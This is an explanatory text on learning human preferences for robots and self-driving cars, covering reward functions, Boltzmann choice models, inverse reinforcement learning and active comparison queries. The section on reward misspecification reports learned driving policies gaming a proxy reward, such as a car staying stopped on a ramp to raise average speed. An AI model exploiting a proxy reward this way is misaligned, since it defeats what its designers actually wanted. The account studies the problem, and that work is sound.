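# Learning Human Preferences to Predict People and to Specify Robot Behaviour

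## What is preference learning, and what are its two uses?

Preference learning means using evidence such as people's actions, corrections and choices between options to estimate what they want. The estimate is usually a function that gives higher scores to the courses of action a person prefers. Roboticists use such functions both to predict what a person will do next and to decide what a robot should do.

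A four-way stop calls for both uses of preference learning. When a driverless car and a human driver arrive at the same moment, the driverless car needs to predict whether the human will yield, and it needs a setting for how readily to go first. The robotaxi company Waymo recently changed that setting. In an NPR interview, KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Wall Street Journal technology reporter Katherine Bindley said that early Waymo cars always let the other driver go in a tie. The company has since made them "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. They now drive more like people. Observers have seen some of them change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn, though Waymo told Bindley that it had not set out to bend any rules.

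Many human drivers don't signal, so a self-driving car has to allow for that, even though few passengers would ask their own car to drive that way.

### States, trajectories and rewards

The field takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of both cars. An action is what the robot does at that moment, such as pressing the accelerator by some amount. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a car's path over five seconds. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state.

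A reward function gives a number to each state and action, or to a whole trajectory, with higher meaning more preferred. Nobody could learn a separate number for every possible trajectory, so researchers describe trajectories by features: measurable properties such as speed or distance to other cars. The simplest reward function is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is the list of its features, and w is a list of weights. Learning what someone prefers means learning w. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and gave driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down directly.

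Suppose the human driver at the junction cares about two features, seconds of delay (weight −0.5) and whether the other car has to brake (weight −1). Going first delays the driver by one second and makes the other car brake, for a reward of −1.5. Yielding delays the driver by five seconds but doesn't make the other car brake, for a reward of −2.5, so the driver prefers to go first.

Anything missing from φ has no effect on the reward. This driver is indifferent to hitting a cyclist, because neither feature involves cyclists. Linearity also means that more of a feature is always better or always worse, so an intermediate amount is never best. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes this problem in a robot that played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot could hit the ball anywhere in a wide region, but the shots that maximised a linear reward always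 landed near the region's corners, wherever the user's favourite target was. Designers can often fix this by adding a feature, such as the squared distance from a desired speed, if they know they need it.

### Why learn a reward instead of writing one?

Written rewards go wrong in ways their designers do not foresee. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway with an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a learned policy controlled the car that had to merge. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed, which seems like nearly the same goal. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway no longer had to slow down to let it in, but it also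 lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

This mistake is easy to make. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same traffic simulator in *Correlated Proxies* and found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary human-like driving, and that this correlation disappeared only when a program optimised for speed.

Published reward functions for driving have similar flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine of them to score two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The researchers then calculated how high the crash risk could be under each function before staying parked scored higher than driving. Even under the strictest function,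 a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score higher than staying parked.

The designers have a partial excuse, because a heavy crash penalty early in training can teach a car never to move, and one of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game. But all eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had written a linear function and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. That procedure fits the reward to the situations the designers happened to test.

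Hardly anyone can say how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. Preference learning estimates such weights from judgements that almost anyone can make, such as that a crash is worse than a parked car.

### From rewards to choices

To get from choices back to weights, a learner needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's preferences turn into behaviour. Assuming that people always pick the best option will not do, because a single slip would contradict it. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning:

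P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

The probability of a choice c grows exponentially with its value U(c). When the options are trajectories, U is the reward R, and when outcomes are uncertain, U is the expected value. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

To turn the proportionality into a probability, divide by the sum over all the options. With only two options, a and b, this gives:

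P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / [exp(β U(a)) + exp(β U(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [U(a) − U(b)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In their version, each item has a positive strength, and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. Setting each item's strength to exp(β U) makes the two formulas identical.

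For the driver at the junction, the difference in value is 1. At β = 1 the probability of going first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. At β = 3 it is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 per cent. Two drivers with the same preferences can therefore behave differently, with one yielding about one time in four and the other about one time in twenty. The probability depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so tripling every weight has the same effect as tripling β.

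Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the Boltzmann rule's exponential form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. The Boltzmann rule is the maximum-entropy distribution that fits this fact, roughly the one that adds no further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

Under this rule, the ratio P(a)/P(b) depends only on a and b, not on the other options, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The opening chapter of Truong, Haupt and Koyejo's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) makes this property a central theme, covering how it simplifies modelling and where it fails. It fails at the junction if we add a third option, yielding while creeping forward a few centimetres, and give it the same value as ordinary yielding. At β = 1, the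 predicted chance that the driver goes first then falls from 73 to 58 per cent, although nothing about the driver has changed. The prediction therefore depends heavily on which options the learner thinks the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that for many kinds of behaviour the learner has to guess them.

People's errors are also more systematic than the model assumes. The Boltzmann rule treats errors as random, with worse mistakes being rarer, but Tan and colleagues point to loss aversion, framing effects and other well-documented habits that skew choices consistently in one direction.

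### What people can offer as evidence

Jeon and colleagues show how to interpret many kinds of human feedback as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options, even when the person did not think of it as choosing. These kinds of feedback differ in the set of options and in how much they burden the person.

- Demonstrations. The person performs the task or steers the robot through it, and the learner treats the result as a choice among all possible trajectories. This is rich evidence, but expensive. Bıyık notes that good demonstrations can take real expertise and that robot arms with many joints are awkward to steer. Some people cannot demonstrate at all: in a shorter article, Bıyık, in *Learning from Humans for Adaptive Interaction*, gives the case of people with paralysis who use a walking exoskeleton.
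- Comparisons. The person watches two trajectories and picks one. This takes little skill, but each answer carries little information, so the cost is the time it takes to answer many questions. Choosing the questions well can bring the number down.
- Corrections. The person pushes the robot off its path while it moves, and the learner treats that push as a choice among all the pushes the person might have made. Somebody has to be within reach and paying attention when the robot goes wrong.
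- Ratings. The person gives a score, or just approval or disapproval. Ratings are quick to give and hard to keep consistent. People tend to reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a performance that earned praise last week may earn none today.
- Language. "Avoid the rug" costs the speaker almost nothing. The difficulty moves to the learner, which has to work out which trajectories fit the words. A robot that never moves complies perfectly with "Do not go into the water". The learner can discount that reading, because a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so.

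All of these share one mathematical form, so a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward.

### Predicting and specifying

Both uses were there almost from the start. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it both as a way for machines to acquire skilled behaviour and as a way to find out what reward a "natural system" is optimising. Bıyık gives the modern equivalents. With a learned reward, a robot can carry out a task without the expert who used to do it, and a car can anticipate the cars around it. He describes autonomous cars that fail to change lanes because their software does not predict that other drivers will slow down for a car that nudges in.

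Prediction needs a model of what people will do, including their mistakes, while specification needs a model of what they would want done. For example, a car predicting the driver at the junction uses the whole distribution given by the Boltzmann rule, and at β = 1 it should be ready for the 27 per cent chance that the driver yields. An engineer who wants a car to act on that driver's behalf would keep U, discard β, and have the car go first every time.

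That is the right thing to do only if the yielding was a slip. Perhaps the driver sometimes yields out of courtesy, which neither feature captures, or the driver may have been looking at a phone. The reason hardly matters for predicting the driver, as long as the predicted frequency of yielding is right, but it matters a great deal for deciding how the car itself should drive. Whether behaviour alone can reveal the reason is a hard question. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, rather than copy their driving.

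Even without human error, specification is riskier than prediction. A predictor mostly deals with the kinds of trajectories people produce, which are also the kinds in its data. A robot that maximises a learned reward searches for the highest-scoring trajectory it can find, which may look like nothing in the data. Laidlaw and colleagues count both learned and written rewards as proxies, meaning functions that correlate with the true reward over some ordinary range of behaviour. In their experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language models, optimising a proxy without restraint produced worse results than the ordinary behaviour they started from, and penalising departures from that behaviour helped. A reward function's success at predicting human drivers is therefore rather weak evidence that a car can safely maximise it.

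Researchers in the fields behind preference learning mostly had one of its two uses in mind. Economists wanted to explain behaviour. They inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences which obey certain axioms can be written as a utility function. Cognitive scientists wanted to explain how people understand one another. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled an onlooker's inference of someone's goal as planning run in reverse. Control engineers wanted to specify behaviour, so they wrote down a cost function and computed the motion that minimised it. These fields still use different terms for related quantities. Knox and colleagues point out that a control engineer's cost is a reward with the sign flipped, while utility theory's "utility" is the total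 reward of a trajectory. Students can now learn most of this in one graduate course, Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), which its teachers describe as "assembled from six fields that rarely talk".

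## How can preferences be inferred from what people do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. The learner needs a record of what the person did and a model of the environment, which lists the states, the actions and the chance that each action leads to each next state. It also needs a human model, which describes how people's preferences lead to their actions. Without one, the learner can't tell whether a driver who ended up in a ditch meant to go there or made a mistake.

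### Why a reward of zero explains everything

The simplest model of human behaviour assumes that people always act optimally. Under that model, a reward of zero in every state fits any behaviour, because every course of action earns the same total and is therefore optimal. For the same reason, a zero reward can't be used to predict which action a person will take.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* took the key difficulty to be that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then used a heuristic to choose the one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. Linear programming, a standard way of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, finds the chosen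 reward efficiently. Two of their algorithms need the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations where nobody has watched them. Another needs only a finite set of trajectories.

The heuristic rules out the zero solution, but there is no particular reason to think that people's real preferences are the ones that make the alternatives look worst. It can make someone who slightly prefers the motorway appear to detest every other road.

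### Copying behaviour without finding the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot can match an expert's performance without knowing the expert's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the only thing that matters about a policy is how much of each feature it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

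Here π is the policy, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later moments count for less. The policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π). A robot whose μ equals the expert's therefore earns the same reward as the expert, whatever w is. The algorithm gets there in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
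3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the margin is smaller than some tolerance.

At that point, some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the expert's μ. The robot can pick a policy at random from the mixture at the start of each run, or a designer can look through the collection and choose one.

Abbeel and Ng tried this in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm recognisably copied all five. The weights it inferred mostly made sense, with collisions negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any in the way. The weight on collisions came out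 very slightly positive for this style, although the driver was indifferent to them. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees good performance but not correct weights.

Matching also copies the expert's mistakes. If the expert has an accident in one run out of a hundred, a robot that matches the expert's features exactly will have accidents at the same rate.

### Giving each reward a probability

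Any method that returns a single reward hides how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept them all and gave each one a probability. The learner starts with a prior, meaning its probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by how likely the observed actions are under each reward:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

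P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a; R))

The second line is the Boltzmann rule, where Q* is the total reward a person could expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Under this rule, a mistake lowers a reward's probability without ruling it out. The zero reward also remains possible, but it makes every action equally likely, so any reward that favours what the person did fits the behaviour better.

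The prior can encode what the designer already believes, for instance that only a few states matter much. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under one such prior, provided the person acts optimally and the learner knows their whole policy.

How strongly an action indicates a person's preferences depends on β. Suppose a driver at a four-way stop is either cautious or hurried, with equal probability. A cautious driver values yielding at 2 and going at 0, while a hurried driver values yielding at 0 and going at 1. At β = 1, a hurried driver goes 73 per cent of the time and a cautious one 12 per cent. If the driver goes, the probability that they are hurried therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86.

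| | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cautious driver goes | 12% | 40% |
| Chance that a hurried driver goes | 73% | 55% |
| Probability of "hurried" after the driver goes | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Chance that this driver goes next time | 65% | 49% |
| Average value of going | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Average value of yielding | 0.28 | 0.84 |

At β = 0.2, both types behave so erratically that the learner can infer little from one observation. It would have to see this driver go six times in a row to become as confident as it is after one observation at β = 1.

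The last three rows show the difference between prediction and specification. To predict the driver's next move, the learner averages the behaviour of the two types, weighted by their probabilities. To act on the driver's behalf, it should average their rewards, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. At β = 0.2 the two calculations give different answers. The driver is probably hurried, and a hurried driver would want to go, but yielding has the higher average reward because a cautious driver has twice as much at stake. This result depends on putting both drivers' values on one scale and on having the right β, and the learner usually has to guess both.

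Nobody can fill in such a table for more than a handful of candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's program took a random walk through the possible rewards, spending more time on the more probable ones, and averaged the rewards it visited. In randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

### Maximum entropy: observed minus expected

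Ramachandran and Amir applied the Boltzmann rule to each action in turn. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to whole trajectories:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all possible trajectories. There is no separate β because scaling w has the same effect as changing β.

The action-by-action and whole-route rules can give different predictions when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-by-action rule splits drivers evenly at the first fork and again at the next, so it gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The whole-route rule gives each route a third. Under the action-by-action rule, the best route may not be the most probable.

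Learning means finding the weights that make the observed trajectories most likely. The logarithm of the probability above is w · φ(ξ) − log Z(w), and its slope with respect to w, averaged over the observed trajectories, is:

gradient = (average features observed) − (average features the model expects)

If people drive on motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. The process stops when the observed and predicted averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. Many different mixtures of behaviour can satisfy that condition. Ziebart and colleagues' rule selects the one with maximum entropy, which makes some trajectories more likely than others only as far as matching the features requires.

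Inference can still go wrong for the driver in the first worked example, whose true weights are −0.5 per second of delay and −1 for making someone brake. If going causes one second of delay and yielding causes five, this driver goes 73 per cent of the time at β = 1. Over many such encounters, the average delay is 2.1 seconds and someone brakes in 73 per cent of cases. A learner whose weights start at zero predicts three seconds and 50 per cent. The gradient is therefore −0.9 for delay and +0.23 for braking, and following it until the weights converge gives about −0.24 and +0.06.

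These weights reproduce the 73 per cent exactly, but the sign on braking is wrong. A car that maximised this reward would accept almost a quarter of a second's delay to make another car brake. The model also predicts badly when the situation changes. At a junction where yielding causes a delay of only two seconds, the real driver goes 38 per cent of the time, but the learned model predicts 57 per cent. Data from junctions with different delays would fix this, because delay and braking would no longer vary together.

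Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and trained their model on a fifth of the usable trips. They then gave the model the start and end of each remaining trip, and its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 79 per cent of the distance on average. An action-by-action model reached 77 or 78 per cent, depending on how the researchers extracted routes from it.

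Predicting that taxi drivers would take the fastest route scored 72 per cent, so much of their predictability comes from wanting to get there quickly. The learned preferences raised the score by a modest but useful amount. Ziebart and colleagues also wanted to use the weights to recommend routes, but they tested only how well the weights predicted them.

### How people read one another

People routinely make this kind of inference. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) examined whether the mathematics of IRL also describes how they do it. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Every animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading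 for each goal.

In the model, each step carried a penalty proportional to its length, and the dot chose steps by the Boltzmann rule. Bayes' rule then gave the probability of each goal, given the path so far. The researchers compared several versions. In one, the dot kept a single goal throughout, so a change of direction could only be noise. In others, it could change goals or visit a subgoal on the way. A crude alternative used only the latest step and selected whichever goal the dot had just moved towards.

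The version in which goals can change fitted people's ratings best, and Baker and colleagues describe its predictions as very accurate across all conditions. It captured some fairly subtle reasoning. In some mazes, a wall stood between the dot and goal B, and the wall was either solid or had a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants initially thought B less likely than when it took the same path around a solid wall, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

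Because the researchers drew the dots' paths themselves, the fit shows that onlookers interpret movement as if others planned roughly rationally, but it does not show whether people actually plan this way. A robot that reasons as onlookers do could also share their misreadings.

The maze model also assumed that the dot could see everything, but people sometimes take detours because they don't know about the gap. *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, later extended the model to infer what someone believes as well as what they want. This is much harder, because either a false belief or an unusual preference can explain the same detour.

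### Learning from corrections and interventions

Correcting a robot is often easier than demonstrating a whole task, because the person has to show only what to change. Suppose that a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee 50 centimetres above a table and someone pushes it down to 20. The learner bends the planned trajectory to follow the push and then compares the features of the two versions:

new w = old w + η [φ(corrected trajectory) − φ(planned trajectory)]

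The number η sets the size of the step. This update is close to the maximum-entropy gradient, with the robot's plan in place of the model's expectation. Here the weight on height goes down, so the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the task and next time. But people rarely push in exactly one direction. If the shove also brings the cup five centimetres closer to the person, the robot learns that they like hot coffee near them, even if they didn't intend to move it closer.

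An intervention is a blunter kind of correction, in which a supervisor takes over the controls. Standard methods train the robot to copy what the supervisor did at that moment. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, learn more from each takeover by also using predictions of where the robot was heading. Their simulated car shows the supervisor where its current action would lead over the next second, and the supervisor takes over if they see a crash coming. The program then assumes that the supervisor would prefer their action to the car's both now and at the next few predicted positions, where the danger would be greater.

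Training on these pairs makes the supervisor's action more probable relative to the car's. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities in place of values. The car also learns by imitating the supervisor's actions directly. The method never uses a reward function.

After 10,000 steps of training with a human supervising, the car completed 76 per cent of test drives, compared with 46 per cent for the best rival method and 95 per cent for the human expert. The supervisor was in control for 29 per cent of those steps, and the whole experiment took 12 minutes. A policy that only imitated 20,000 steps of recorded human driving completed none of its drives.

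Cai and colleagues got the best results by extending each preference four steps, or 0.4 seconds, into the predicted future. Performance fell when they extended it further, because the right correction now may be wrong half a second later. The method assumes that the supervisor always knows the best action and carries it out accurately. A nervous supervisor who grabs the controls at every close pass would presumably make the car too cautious. The researchers tested the method only in simulators, on driving and robot-arm tasks.

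### What people use now

The early algorithms listed every state and solved a planning problem each time the weights changed, which is infeasible when the states are camera images. Choosing features by hand also becomes hard. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even putting a peg in a hole has a complicated reward when the robot works from pixels.

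The maximum-entropy idea has lasted better than the original algorithm. Modern versions often replace the weighted sum with a neural network and estimate the expected features from a sample of trajectories, because there are too many to sum over. A related approach trains one network to distinguish human behaviour from the robot's, while the robot's policy learns to produce behaviour that the network mistakes for human. This scales well but can need a lot of practice. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind completed only 14 per cent of its test drives after a million steps.

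Another option is to keep the number of unknowns very small. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, describe each nearby driver by a single angle α:

R = R_own cos α + R_group sin α

R_own covers things like keeping to a desired speed, and R_group covers safe gaps and considerate lane changes. An angle α of 0° means pure self-interest, and 90° means pure altruism. The program uses Bayesian IRL, with the maximum-entropy likelihood, to keep a running estimate of α from the driver's last few moments of movement. A separate neural network uses that estimate as one of its inputs to predict trajectories. On two datasets of recorded highway traffic, the system predicted trajectories more accurately than the existing methods the researchers compared it with. IRL is useful in this predictor even though it estimates only one number per driver.

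Applying inferred rewards in a new environment remains difficult. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that several rewards fit even unlimited demonstrations. This may do no harm in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, but the same rewards can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Many methods take any reward that fits, and Lazzati and Metelli cite several experiments in which the resulting behaviour did not carry over. They propose planning with the average of the rewards that fit, as Ramachandran and Amir did, but with a different prior. They show that treating all rewards within fixed bounds as equally likely makes some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations.

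## How can a robot learn preferences by asking people to compare options?

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use a keyboard to steer a robot arm with seven joints, and many struggled. When the researchers ran Bayesian IRL on these demonstrations, the resulting robot often did not even reach for its target.

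Comparisons avoid this problem because the person only has to pick the better of two trajectories. A numerical score would carry more information, but Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) point out in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people can't reliably put a number on a robot's action. When comparing trajectories, people also judge the robot's behaviour, which helps when they want a car to drive more timidly than they do.

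Each choice between two options gives the robot little information, at most one bit. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible reward functions, and people's mistakes lower that number. For this reason, much of the research is about active queries, which are comparisons the robot selects because their answers are likely to be informative. Zhao (2024) notes in *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI* that without active queries, the user has to work out which data the robot needs.

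### Each answer cuts the space of weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between the features of trajectories A and B. A person with weights w prefers A exactly when w · ψ is positive.

Each possible w is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points where w · ψ = 0 form a flat surface through the origin, at right angles to ψ. This surface is a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. People whose w lies on one side prefer A, and people whose w lies on the other side prefer B. If people never made mistakes, each answer would eliminate one side, and a series of answers would leave a narrowing wedge of possible w.

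All these cuts pass through the origin, so the robot can learn the direction of w, but not its length, from error-free answers. Doubling every weight leaves every preference unchanged, so researchers usually consider only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

People do make mistakes, so the learner reweights the two sides instead of deleting one. If the person picks A, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives:

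new P(w) ∝ old P(w) × 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ))

Weights far on A's side keep almost all their probability, weights close to the surface keep about half, and weights far on B's side lose almost all of theirs. Later answers can outweigh a mistaken one.

### Choosing what to ask

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so learners usually pick one question at a time. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the question that removes the most "volume" from the distribution over weights:

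maximise over A and B: min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

E is an average over the learner's current distribution, and 1 − P(A | w) is the share of the probability at w that the answer "A" would remove. The objective uses the smaller of the two terms to guard against the less helpful answer. It is highest when the learner considers both answers equally likely, which sounds like a sensible way to cut the space in half.

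But the two answers can be equally likely for different reasons. Half of the candidate weights may firmly favour A and half B, or every candidate may be indifferent, as happens when A and B are the same trajectory. In that case, P(A | w) is ½ for every w, so the objective equals ½. No question can score higher, because the two expected probabilities add up to 1. The answer then halves the probability of every w, so the distribution keeps its shape and the robot learns nothing.

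In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved this result and explained why volume removal had still worked in practice. The numerical search for the best question tends to get stuck before it reaches the useless optimum, often at a more informative question. But it can still end up at a pair of almost identical options. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

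*Asking Easy Questions* proposed maximising information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the weights they might have. The best questions are therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to answer. Two identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

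### A worked example

Suppose a car is learning how someone likes to change lanes. The features are speed and the gap to the next car, each in some convenient unit. The learner considers four weight vectors equally likely: (5, 1) and (4, 1), which mostly value speed, and (1, 4) and (2, 4), which mostly value the gap. It can ask one of three questions:

- Identical: A and B are the same lane change, so ψ = (0, 0).
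- Trade-off: A is one unit faster, but B leaves one unit more gap, so ψ = (1, −1).
- Obvious: A is one unit faster and also leaves one unit more gap, so ψ = (1, 1).

For the trade-off, w · ψ is 4, 3, −3 and −2 for the four candidates. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities of choosing A, and the formulas above give the rest.

| | Identical | Trade-off | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
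| Chance that (5, 1) picks A | 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Chance that (4, 1) picks A | 50% | 95% | 99.3% |
| Chance that (1, 4) picks A | 50% | 5% | 99.3% |
| Chance that (2, 4) picks A | 50% | 12% | 99.8% |
| Volume-removal score | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| Learner's uncertainty (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Person's average uncertainty (bits) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.001 |

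Volume removal ranks the identical pair first, slightly ahead of the trade-off. Information gain ranks the trade-off first by a wide margin. It also rejects the obvious question, because anyone could answer it and the answer would give the learner almost no information.

If the person chooses A in the trade-off, the combined probability of the two speed-loving candidates rises from 50 to 92 per cent. Repeating the question would hardly separate them, because both favour A. The learner would need a different question, such as whether the person would accept two units of speed in exchange for nine units of gap. Under (5, 1), the person would accept with a probability of 73 per cent, and under (4, 1), they would refuse with the same probability. A car that only has to drive acceptably could stop before asking this, because the two candidates would make the same choice in most traffic.

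### Do people find the questions easier?

*Asking Easy Questions* compared both objectives in experiments with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. In each task, each participant answered 15 questions generated with each objective, in random order and without knowing which objective had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the trajectory that maximised the reward learned from those questions.

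People give fewer wrong answers when the questions are easier. In the driving task, simulated users made an average of 3.5 mistakes when questions were chosen by information gain and 5.3 when they were chosen by volume removal. Adding an "about equal" button cut these numbers to 1.7 and 2.2. The button requires a slightly different human model, with a threshold below which people can't perceive a difference between the options.

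Information gain also provides a natural point for the robot to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum expected information gain for each question, based on the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes. The robot stops when no question meets its minimum. Setting these minimums is a judgement call, since the designer must decide how many bits of information justify taking a given amount of a person's time.

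*Asking Easy Questions* included a proof that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible sequence, but the longer 2020 paper, by many of the same people, says that information gain has no such guarantee. Volume removal has one, but only for the volume removed, which may have little to do with learning, as the identical pair shows. Bıyık and colleagues also cite a finding that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't understood something it has learned.

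### Starting from a demonstration

A poor demonstration still rules out a lot. Someone who steers an arm clumsily towards a cup has at least shown that they want it to go to the cup. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses demonstrations for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it. The starting distribution is:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D w · Σφ(ξ_D))

The sum adds up the features of the demonstrated trajectories ξ_D. The parameter β_D measures how well people demonstrate, and the researchers set it low, at 0.02 in most of their experiments. The robot then uses comparisons to update the distribution, as before.

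Bıyık and colleagues proved that when a robot chooses questions by their expected information gain, collecting demonstrations before asking the questions is at least as good as collecting them afterwards. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is given, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. In their simulations, collecting demonstrations first had a consistent but small advantage.

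Having at least one demonstration made a bigger difference. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner estimated the weights as well as it did with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a task with the Fetch arm. With the arm, three demonstrations gave worse estimates than one. The researchers' explanation was that good demonstrations are harder to give on the arm, and that several bad ones make the learner confident in the wrong weights.

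In the study with 15 people, each participant trained the arm twice, once using Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle, and the researchers then tested it in a different layout from the one used in training. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them would choose DemPref for a similar task. IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, so when the obstacle was closer to the arm than in training, the arm prioritized staying away from it over reaching the goal.

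Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, though. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained about the wait. One also found it hard to tell what the two trajectories were meant to show. This version still used volume removal, which may be part of the reason.

### Asking several questions at once

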